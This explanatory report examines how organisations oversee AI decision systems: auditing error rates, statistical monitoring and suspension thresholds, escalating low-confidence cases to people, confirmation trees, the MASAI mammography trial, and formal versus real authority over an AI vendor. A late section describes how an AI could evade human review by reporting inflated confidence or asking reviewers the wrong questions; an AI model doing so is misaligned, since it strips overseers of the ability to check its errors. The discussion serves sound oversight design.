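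Measuring an AI checker's error rates can take more human work than the checker saves. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight language models grade one another's answers, which made 56 pairs. They calculated whether measuring the grader's error rates would take fewer human labels than measuring the other model's accuracy directly. It would have taken fewer in only six pairs on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. The best result came when GPT-5.5, a strong model, checked a much weaker one. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, its verdicts were 84% accurate, but the method would have needed four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Using another AI to audit the best available system may therefore not reduce the human work.

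Lee and colleagues found much the same on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers. None of the seven AI judges they tested beat human labels alone. One did on an easier benchmark, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

#### Prediction-powered inference

There is a safer way to use an AI checker, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced. The checker reads every claim, and people establish the right answer for a random sample. The sample then shows how far the checker's verdicts are off on average, and the insurer corrects for it:

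estimate = share the checker flags among the other claims + (share actually wrong in the sample − share the checker flags in the sample)

Suppose 15 of the 500 sampled claims (3.0%) are wrong. The checker flagged 3.4% of the sample but 2.6% of the remaining 9,500 claims. This suggests that the sample happened to have a higher error rate than the rest, so the estimated error rate falls to 2.6 + (3.0 − 3.4) = 2.2%.

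The estimate is right on average even if the checker is biased, because the same bias is in both of the checker's figures and cancels out. A poor checker can still add noise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) limits this noise by multiplying both figures by a weight chosen from the data. The weight approaches zero if the checker is useless, which leaves the ordinary estimate from the sample.

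If the checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of right answers, the best weight is about 0.6. With 500 human answers, the standard error then falls from 0.63 points to 0.46, which would take about 930 human answers without the checker. The checker usefully reduces the amount of human work needed but comes nowhere near replacing it.

The method needs correct answers for the sample. If the insurer instead used the verdicts of its auditor, which catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of correct claims, it would get a precise estimate of the share of claims that auditor would flag, 5.12%. Lee and colleagues add that the method can go wrong if the sample comes from a period with a different error rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works after such a change as long as the checker's own rates stay the same. Fiedler's results give reason to doubt that those rates will stay the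 same after an upgrade, so a fresh sample each month is safer.

### Which decisions to sample

A simple random sample gives every claim the same chance of being chosen, which wastes effort if the insurer knows where most of the errors are. Suppose 1,000 of the month's claims are complex, with an 11% error rate, and the other 9,000 are simple, with a 1% error rate. The overall rate is still 2%. The table compares ways of choosing 500 claims, assuming the auditor can establish the right answer.

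| Sample | Complex claims | Simple claims | Errors in the sample | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 50 | about 450 | 10 | 0.63 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 50 | 450 | 10 | 0.61 points |
| Stratified, for the greatest precision | 130 | 370 | 18 | 0.54 points |
| Risk-based, complex claims only | 500 | 0 | 55 | No overall estimate |

In a stratified sample, the insurer picks claims at random within each group, then weights each group's error rate by its share of all claims. Without the weighting, the third sample would give an estimated error rate of 3.6%. The risk-based sample finds over five times as many errors as the random one, so it is the best choice for learning how the AI fails, but it provides no information about 90% of the decisions.

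A stratified sample can give a less accurate estimate than a simple random sample if the audits are divided badly among the groups. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 benchmark questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. Dividing the 200 in proportion to the size of each group gave a typical error of 2.46 points. Dividing them equally gave 4.56 points, because it put too many audits in small groups. The standard formula gives a typical error of about 2.8 points for a simple random sample. The model's stated confidence was often too high, but this did no harm because the researchers used it only to sort the answers.

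Any of these samples can miss a failure in a small category of claims. Suppose the AI starts wrongly refusing every claim with a handwritten invoice, and these make up 0.5% of the total, or 50 a month. The overall error rate rises from 2% to about 2.5%, a smaller change than the standard error of a perfect audit of 500 claims. The sample has an 8% chance of containing none of the 50. The insurer's usual auditor has a 22% chance of recognising none of these errors, and only a 19% chance of recognising three or more, enough to suggest a pattern.

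If the insurer suspected a problem with handwritten invoices, auditing 20 decisions in that category would settle the question. Knowing which categories to suspect is harder. Complaints can suggest some, as can recent changes to forms, policies or the AI itself. It makes sense to keep most of the audit random, so that the overall estimate stays valid, and use the rest to check the suspected categories.

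### When to suspend the system

An overseer who looks at the figures every month and decides each time whether they seem bad enough to act on will probably react to noise or explain away a real decline. Setting a threshold in advance avoids both problems, but checking against it every month requires something other than ordinary confidence intervals. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that these are valid only when the sample size is fixed beforehand, not when someone keeps checking and stops once the result looks alarming. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

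*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes a solution as a series of bets. Suppose the insurer will tolerate an error rate of up to 3% and wants to know quickly if it reaches 6%. The insurer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on every audited claim that the AI's error rate is above 3%. Each wrong decision doubles the money, and each right one reduces it by about 3.1%. If the true error rate is 3%, these odds are fair, so the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 5%, however long the insurer keeps checking. The insurer suspends the system if the money reaches £20.

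If the true error rate is 6% from the start, the money reaches £20 after a little under 300 audits on average. That is less than three weeks at 500 audits a month, but it assumes an auditor who is always right. For an imperfect one, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to convert the threshold:

flagged-rate threshold = f + (d − f) × error-rate threshold

The insurer's usual auditor flags 5.68% of audited decisions when the AI's error rate is at the 3% limit, and 7.36% when it is 6%. These rates are much harder to tell apart than the better auditor's, so the alarm takes about 1,300 audits, or two and a half months. That is about two months longer than with the better auditor, and in those extra months the AI makes roughly 1,200 more mistakes.

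In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) speed this up by combining a sequential alarm with prediction-powered inference. The alarm goes off when the system's average error rate since launch clearly exceeds its earlier rate by more than a set tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds however good or bad the AI checker is.

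An average since launch is slow to reflect a rise in errors, though. If the AI gets 2% wrong for a year and then 6%, its average doesn't pass 3% for another four months, even if every error is known. The betting scheme has a similar weakness, because a long run of good results leaves very little money to bet with. The insurer could start a new bet every month, but then a false alarm will happen eventually. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors loan-risk models month by month, allows for false alarms but guarantees that, at the 5% level, the average wait for one is at least 20 months if the model's behaviour stays constant. An insurer would probably find that tolerable if a suspension lasts a few days.

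The threshold should also depend on what replaces the system. If the insurer suspends an AI that gets 6% of claims wrong and gives the work to handlers who get 8% wrong, it will get more claims wrong. A 3% threshold is reasonable if the insurer can go back to last month's version of the AI, or suspend only the category that is failing. If people would take over all the claims, the threshold would have to be above 8%, unless the AI's failures are unusually harmful. The insurer must also decide in advance who may switch the system back on.

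### Rescreening cervical smears

US laboratories have long audited their human screeners in a similar way. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that its screeners judge negative. The sample must include both randomly chosen smears and smears from women at higher risk. The laboratory must finish re-examining them before it reports the results, so it can correct any mistake it finds before the patient hears.

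They also include a check based on later outcomes. When a woman has a serious abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must recheck all her available negative smears from the previous five years. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must tell her physician and issue an amended report.

The 10% review catches few errors. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008) compared rapid prescreening, 10% random review and a third method based on clinical risk, using 6,135 smears followed over a year. Routine screening detected 71.3% of the abnormal smears.

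| Extra check | Missed abnormalities found |
|---|---|
| Random review of 10% of negative smears | 7 |
| Review of negative smears from higher-risk women | 32 |
| Quick look at every smear before routine screening | 132 |

The quick look raised the share of abnormal smears detected to 92.2%. Neither the 10% review nor the risk-based review made a significant difference. The quick look took twice as long as the 10% review but no longer than the risk-based one. It also produced more false alarms, and about a third of the abnormalities it detected were not real.

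These figures imply that routine screening missed about 180 abnormal smears. A 10% sample would contain about 18 of them, so even perfect reviewers could have caught only a tenth. The actual reviewers found seven, which suggests that they missed more than half of the errors in the sample. The review therefore caught few of the laboratory's errors, and it would also underestimate the error rate unless corrected for the ones reviewers missed.

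A quick review of every smear worked here because the screeners had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal ones. It would work less well for the insurer's AI, because the AI would have been right about most of the claims a reviewer picked out.

Under the US rules, supervisors also use the 10% review to judge individual screeners. They must base each screener's maximum workload partly on the results and reconsider it at least every six months. In a laboratory like the one Tavares and colleagues studied, a supervisor would be judging all the screeners on a total of three or four discovered errors.

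## Choosing which cases go to a person

An audit usually finds an error after the customer has received the answer. If the insurer could tell in advance which answers were likely to be wrong, it could send those claims to a handler first and leave the rest to the AI. The usual guide is the AI's confidence, its estimate of the chance that its answer is right. But sending a claim the AI is unsure about to a handler only improves the result if the handler is less likely than the AI to get that claim wrong.

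### Confidence thresholds

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow's work, published in 1957 and 1970, on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could either name a character or reject it and leave it to somebody else. Under Chow's rule, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for a rejection, the machine should reject a character whenever its chance of misnaming it is above d.

For the insurer, a rejection means paying a handler, who may also get the claim wrong. The rule then becomes:

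escalate if the AI's chance of error > handler's chance of error + (cost of the handler's time ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose an error costs an insurer £500 on average, and a handler takes 45 minutes to review a claim, at a cost of £20. The review cost is 4% of the cost of an error. Adding the handler's usual error rate of 8% gives a threshold of 12%, so the insurer should escalate claims on which the AI's chance of error is above 12%, meaning its confidence is below 88%.

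Higher stakes make the handler's time matter less, but they don't make the handler more accurate. If the AI has a 3% chance of getting a £200,000 fire claim wrong and the handler has an 8% chance, the AI's answer is still more likely to be right. The size of the claim may justify a second check before payment, but not replacing the AI's answer with the handler's.

The 8% is an average over all claims, and claims that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Escalation helps only if people make fewer errors than the AI on the claims that the insurer escalates. Suppose the 5% of claims on which the AI is least confident, 500 a month, contain 80 of its 200 errors.

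| Who decides the 500 claims | Error rate on them | Errors on them | Total errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 16% | 80 | 200 |
| Handlers who find them fairly hard | 12% | 60 | 180 |
| Handlers who find them very hard | 20% | 100 | 220 |

The escalated claims take 375 hours of work a month. If handlers get 12% of them wrong, the insurer spends about 19 hours for each error it avoids, much the same as with the veto and second check. If they get 20% wrong, it spends the same hours and ends up with 20 more errors than without escalation.

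The insurer could find out which row applies by having handlers decide a sample of low-confidence claims without seeing the AI's answers, then establishing the right answers. It would need about 580 claims to distinguish a 12% error rate from a 16% one if the handlers' errors are independent of the AI's, which is more than a month's supply.

Handlers can also outperform the AI on average across the escalated claims even when the threshold is badly placed. Suppose the 100 claims on which the AI is least confident contain 40 of its 80 errors, and the other 400 contain the rest. Handlers who get 12% wrong in both groups do much better than the AI on the first 100, where it gets 40% wrong, but slightly worse on the other 400, where it gets 10% wrong. If the insurer escalated only the 100, it would have 172 errors instead of 180, for 75 hours of work instead of 375. The insurer should therefore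 compare handlers with the AI mainly on claims near the threshold.

### Learning to defer

Using a single threshold assumes that the handler is equally reliable on every claim. Learning to defer, a group of machine-learning methods developed since about 2018, also estimates where the person is likely to be wrong. The system then gives each case to the person or the model, whichever has the lower expected error.

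If we ignore the cost of time, the insurer's simple threshold is 8%. On a claim with a smudged invoice, the AI might have a 10% chance of error and the handler 15%. The simple threshold sends this claim to the handler, while learning to defer leaves it with the AI. On a claim for a burst pipe, the AI might have a 5% chance of error and a handler who used to be a plumber 2%. The simple threshold leaves this claim with the AI, although the handler would do better.

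To learn these differences, the system needs past claims that have both a known correct answer and a handler's independent decision. An insurer whose handlers see only doubtful claims will have no such records for the others. The estimates can also go out of date. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that standard methods treat people's ability as fixed, although it changes with practice and the help they get.

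The person can also choose which cases to hand over, but may not be able to tell which ones the AI handles well. Suppose a handler has 100 storm claims and gets 12% of them wrong. The AI has local weather records for half of the claims and gets 1% of those wrong, but it gets 25% of the others wrong. Its average is 13%, so a handler who can't tell the two kinds apart will sensibly keep all 100 claims and make 12 errors. Giving the AI the claims with weather records would have reduced the errors to six or seven.

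*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the AI with the best accuracy on its own can be a far worse partner than one designed for the cases people will hand over. If travellers never let an AI book their business trips, for example, its designer should make it good at holidays, even if that makes it worse at business travel. The paper's model assumes that people know how well they and the AI perform on average in each category they can recognise, which is optimistic because people often overrate themselves.

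### The fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested whether measurements of people's accuracy at different levels of AI confidence could predict the best division of work. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers converted its raw scores into calibrated probabilities.

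In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x), the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing an AI probability of x.

If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when x is below. Its chance of being right is therefore x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide only where V(x) is higher than that.

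Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but which did better depended on the AI's probability (x). When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants were right less often than the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide those statements and give people the ones in between, along with the AI's probability.

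The researchers then used V(x) to predict the accuracy of five policies. In September 2024, they tested the policies with 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
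| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A probability close to 50% gives a person little information. Dividing the work also saved time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's help. The average across all statements fell to 16 seconds when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest without seeing its probability.

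The predictions were furthest off for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements on which the AI is confident also tend to be easier for people. V(x) doesn't account for this, since it is based on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The assumption was accurate enough to lead to the right policy here, but an insurer should test its chosen policy before relying on it.

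People did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment had the opposite problem, so the right remedy may depend on who is reviewing.

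An August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with access to the web. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best mixed design would give people 13.9% of the statements and be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone, compared with a gain of 2.3 points for GPT-4o on the same sample. People would have to check about 35 statements for each error avoided with Sol, up from about 20 with GPT-4o. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

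These figures are predictions, because the researchers combined Sol's answers with the V(x) they had measured in 2024 instead of running a new experiment with people. They also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol's true score may therefore be higher than 86.4%, which would leave even less for people to correct.

### People and AI rating other AI systems

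AI developers need to check whether their models give true answers and behave safely. Two studies have tested whether people still improve these checks when an AI rater is more accurate overall than they are.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI rater search the web and judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. They ran the rater 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people.

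On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right more often than the AI (71.3% versus 60.5%). Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold and measured the gain on the same sentences, which may slightly exaggerate the gain, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

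They then tried nine ways of helping people with these difficult sentences. Only one clearly worked, which was showing people the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people when the verdict was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. With a majority vote among people who saw only the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%.

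In a later round, the raters had more practice, and unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Escalating cases to unaided people still helped, giving a combined accuracy of 90.3%.

The second study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It covered a wider range of tasks, including difficult science questions, long documents, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving somebody. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the 952 test items right, while a majority vote of people recruited online got 49.9% right. The best rules for choosing between the model's answer and the majority vote, with thresholds set on separate items, reached 69.3%. This is about four more items than the model got right alone,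 which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing which items to send to people could have raised accuracy by almost nine points. The AI's confidence identified few of these items. Even on the 122 items where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right only 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. Sending those items to people would therefore have added errors, whereas in the DeepMind study people were more accurate than the AI by almost 11 points.

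Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to these items, each with an explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but nearly all the clear improvement was on items the AI had got right. When its main answer was wrong, people still adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time and were right in only 22% of those cases, presumably when the second suggestion was correct. People who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. People therefore often copied the AI's mistake on the items that most needed independent human judgement.

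The participants were not experts, and the AI was a small model. A scientist might add much more on the science questions. But together the two results suggest that an organisation can't assume people will do better than an AI on the cases where it is least confident, and that showing people the AI's answer can remove much of the reason for asking them.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Disagreement between a person and an AI can also show which cases need more attention. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a design in which a second person decides only when the first person and the AI, working separately, disagree. This is the tie-breaking design that would leave the insurer with 93 errors if all errors were independent.

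Let H be the chance that a person is right and A the chance that the AI is right. If errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the formulas are:

accuracy = HA + H²(1 − A) + H(1 − H)A

human decisions per case = 1 + H(1 − A) + (1 − H)A

The three terms in the first formula are the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the two people are right and the AI wrong, and where the AI and the second person are right. Rearranging it shows that the tree beats the AI alone only if:

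(H / (1 − H))² > A / (1 − A)

The tree reduces errors only if the AI's ratio of right to wrong answers is below the square of a handler's. At the insurer, a handler is right 11.5 times for every error, and 11.5 squared is about 132. The AI is right 49 times for every error, so the tree helps. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.75%, the tree adds errors. With an AI that gets 0.5% of cases wrong, the tree would produce about 71 errors per 10,000 cases instead of 50.

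The tree takes much less work if the insurer uses it only for the AI's 500 least confident claims. The table assumes that handlers get 12% of those claims wrong and 8% of claims overall, and that each decision takes 45 minutes.

| Arrangement | Total errors a month | Hours of human work | Hours per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | 0 | – |
| One handler decides the 500 least confident claims | 180 | 375 | 19 |
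| Tree on the 500 least confident claims | 144 | 466 | 8 |
| Tree on all 10,000 claims | 93 | 8,226 | 77 |

Escalating a claim to one handler discards the AI's answer, which is right 84% of the time even on these claims. The tree uses that answer and needs a second handler for only about a quarter of the claims. Both results for the tree are best cases, because they assume that errors are independent.

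Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing sets of human and machine decisions on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was consistently less accurate than the machine alone, even after the researchers chose the machine setting that suited the tree best.

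In *Beyond AI advice*, the tree was also more accurate than one person given the AI's advice, on all ten datasets and by about 4.5 points on average. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who had seen the AI's advice switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time.

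The tree was worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who had seen the AI's advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead an independent person too. The tree still performed better overall because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong.

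A hospital that already pays two doctors to read each scan could therefore save work and improve accuracy by replacing one of them with an AI. An organisation whose AI is better than its staff should not expect the tree to improve its answers, but it might still use the tree where the law requires a person to approve every decision.

### Breast cancer screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, in Sweden's public screening programme, tested an AI system that selects which mammograms get two readers. The system gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the system also gives the radiologists decision support. The trial randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to standard double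 reading.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that radiologists found 29% more cancers with the AI than without it (6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000 women), while their reading workload fell by 44%. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that the AI helped find cancers worth treating early, not just harmless ones.

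The extra detection brought few additional false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with the AI and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

In the latest results, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear, were 12% less common in the AI group. This reduction was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse on this measure. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was significantly higher with the AI, by 6.7 percentage points. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

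This is strong evidence that a screening programme can concentrate its radiologists' time on riskier cases without finding fewer cancers. The trial does not separate the benefit of choosing cases from the benefit of decision support, because the women in the AI group got both. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that the increase in detection comes from one randomised trial in one country with one AI system, and that accuracy varies widely between settings. A programme elsewhere should test the system on its own patients before using it.

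Other programmes could use the AI to add human review instead of reducing it. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This approach saves less work but can catch a cancer that both radiologists missed.

### Errors the AI is confident about

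Escalating only the cases where the AI has low confidence misses the errors it makes confidently. In the insurer's case, 120 of the 200 errors are among the 9,500 claims that are not escalated, so they would remain even if the handler made no mistakes on the other 500.

Breast screening has the same gap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of a commercial AI on mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women who later developed an interval cancer would therefore have had only one radiologist read their mammogram. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, in which case a second radiologist wouldn't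 have helped.

Recalibration, as in the fact-checking experiment, can correct an AI that is regularly overconfident. If claims it rates 99% certain are right only 95% of the time, the insurer can treat them as 95% certain. But this works only if the AI is generally more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. On the three sets of conversations involving deception, Xu and colleagues tested 19 measures of GPT-5-mini's confidence and 20 recalibrated versions. None separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance.

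The type of case may be a better guide in such situations. In one of those sets, people caught social manipulation, such as steering a researcher into giving an email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. The numbers were small and the researchers found the pattern afterwards, so it needs testing on new cases. An insurer could look for similar patterns in its audits and send handlers any category of case they judge better than the AI does, however confident the AI is.

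### When too many cases reach people

An escalation rule that reduces errors in a normal month can increase them when the number of doubtful cases suddenly rises. After a storm, the insurer might have 1,500 low-confidence claims in a month instead of 500. If the AI gets 16% of them wrong, it will make 240 errors. Handlers would make 180 at their usual error rate of 12%, but 300 if they rush and the rate rises to 20%.

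Delays also grow faster than the workload. In the simplest queueing model, with one handler and claims arriving at random, the average wait before the handler starts on a claim is:

average time per claim × share of time the handler is busy ÷ share of time the handler is free

If each claim takes 45 minutes, claims wait an average of three working hours for a handler who is busy 80% of the time, and more than 14 hours for one who is busy 95% of the time. A manager who tries to keep every handler fully occupied will create a long queue, even if the handlers can just keep up with incoming claims on average.

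Escalating the 5% of claims the AI is least confident about keeps the workload predictable when the number of claims is steady, but in a month with unusually many doubtful claims, it leaves many of them with the AI. A fixed confidence threshold would send those claims to handlers, but their workload would then rise in such months. The insurer could instead rank claims by how much a handler is likely to reduce the expected harm from errors, and send handlers only as many as they can examine properly. For the rest, it would have to weigh the harm of waiting, as with blocked claims, against the AI's likely errors.

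### When the AI controls the escalation

If the AI's confidence alone decides which cases people review, a change in that confidence can unintentionally remove human review. Suppose an upgrade makes the insurer's AI no more accurate but so much more confident that no claims fall below the threshold. All 200 errors would go out unreviewed, and a manager could take the empty queue as a sign of success.

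The insurer could detect this by checking claims of the kinds that the AI used to escalate. If the AI still gets 16% of them wrong, a sample of 50 will contain about eight errors. The insurer should also send people some of the claims that the AI is confident about. Separate software should pick these at random so that the AI can't predict or influence the choice. People's independent decisions on these claims can then be used both to check the AI's confidence and for learning to defer.

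Incentives can produce the same problem gradually. A vendor paid for every claim it settles automatically has a reason to make its AI sound more confident. Jain and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that a future AI could deliberately sabotage the process of rating AI systems. Such an AI could keep an answer from reaching a person just by reporting high confidence in it. The AI's confidence can still help to set priorities, but some cases should go to a person because of factors the AI doesn't control, such as the size of the claim, a customer's objection or a random draw.

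The AI can also undermine escalation by asking people the wrong questions. In another part of the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini broke each problem into smaller questions, sent people the ones it was unsure about, and combined the answers. On the tests of deception, it asked people about the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, instead of whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The final answer was wrong on all 17 of these items, even though people had taken part in the process.

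## Goals, limits and the power to stop

An insurer with no useful role for people in judging individual claims can still decide what its AI should aim for, what it may do and how long it may continue. People don't need to be good at judging claims to make these decisions, but they do need other information, and each form of control can fail in its own way.

### Controls on the system

| Control | Who acts at the insurer | Information they need | How it fails |
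|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and trade-offs | Directors | How much harm each kind of mistake does | The stated aim leaves out something that matters |
| Restricting permitted actions | The manager who controls the AI's access to other software | What each action could lead to | Several permitted actions add up to a forbidden one |
| Capping losses | The finance director | Normal spending, and the loss the company could bear | Small errors accumulate below the cap |
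| Requiring reversibility | The operations manager | How long errors take to surface | The error surfaces when it is too late to undo |
| Suspending operation | A duty manager | Error rates, complaints and the capacity of the fallback | Nothing can take over the work |
| Making authority expire | Directors | Results from the current term | Renewal becomes a formality |

An aim has to be specific enough to settle how the AI should trade one mistake against another. If refusing a valid claim does five times as much harm as paying an invalid one, as assumed earlier, the AI should pay any claim with more than a 17% chance of being valid. If the directors decide that it does only twice as much harm, the threshold rises to 33%. If they say only that the AI should be "fair and efficient", whoever configures the system will choose the threshold for them.

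Restrictions work best when software outside the AI enforces them. The payment system could refuse to send money to a bank account the customer added in the past week, whatever the AI decides. But a limit of £5,000 per payment won't stop three payments of £4,000 on the same claim unless the payment system also applies the limit to their total.

A cap on daily payments limits the damage from a sudden fault. Suppose the AI decides 500 claims each working day and pays £1,200 on every one, or £600,000 in total, and the insurer sets the cap at £750,000. If a fault raises every payment to £5,000, payments reach the cap after 150 claims. The insurer has overpaid £570,000 that day instead of £1.9 million. But a fault that adds £100 to every payment raises the daily total to only £650,000, which is below the cap, and costs the insurer £1 million over 20 working days. The cap could also stop valid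 payments after a storm, when customers most need them.

Making actions reversible gives the insurer time to find errors. It could hold large payments for a day, let customers reopen a refusal for a year and keep last month's version of the AI ready to run. Each safeguard has to last at least as long as the errors it is meant to catch take to appear. A one-day hold is enough to catch a duplicated payment, but not a fraud that takes three months to discover.

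Whether the insurer can suspend the AI depends on what can take over its work. At 45 minutes a claim, staff would need 7,500 hours a month to decide 10,000 claims without it. Twenty handlers who each work 150 hours could decide 4,000, so the backlog would grow by 6,000 claims a month. A manager with an undisputed right to switch the AI off might reasonably decide to leave it on. To make switching it off practical, the insurer would need more trained staff, an older version of the AI or an agreement with another company.

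If a system's authority expires unless it is renewed, the people who want to keep the system have to show that it is doing well, rather than its critics having to show that it is doing badly. This helps when evidence is scarce or everyone is busy. It fails when the organisation depends on the system too much to refuse renewal, so the organisation has to keep its fallback usable until the renewal date.

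### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this kind of problem in a 1997 paper on firms. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager may have the right to choose between projects but know too little about them to choose well. If some of the projects would be disastrous, approving whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends is better than picking one at random. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the manager still has to approve the choice.

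In their model, the overseer finds out which option is best with probability i, and the subordinate finds out with probability s. The subordinate's favourite option is also best for the overseer with probability c. An informed overseer chooses for themselves, and an uninformed one accepts the subordinate's recommendation. The chance that the overseer gets the best option is therefore:

i + (1 − i)·s·c

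Suppose the insurer's AI vendor always knows which settings suit the vendor best, while the insurer's director has only a 10% chance of working out independently which settings suit the insurer. The vendor then has real authority over 90% of the decisions about settings.

| Director's chance of being informed | Best settings if interests coincide 80% of the time | Best settings if they coincide 50% of the time |
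|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 55% |
| 40% | 88% | 70% |

Better information improves the result by 6 percentage points when the vendor's interests mostly match the insurer's and by 15 points when they match only half the time. The director has the same formal authority in all four cases.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer supervision gives a subordinate less reason to look for good options, because the subordinate's recommendations carry less weight. Raising the director's chance of being informed from 10% to 40% cuts the subordinate's expected reward for becoming informed by a third. This matters for a vendor or an employee, but it less clearly applies to software. Aghion and Tirole were writing about people in firms, so their model can be used to explain how an overseer loses control of an AI system, but not to estimate how often this happens.

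To keep real authority, an overseer needs information that the vendor doesn't control. If the vendor writes the monthly report, chooses the tests and employs the only people who understand the settings, the director can do little except sign. An audit by the insurer's own staff would provide independent information, even if the auditors never changed a claim.

### Utah's prescription pilots

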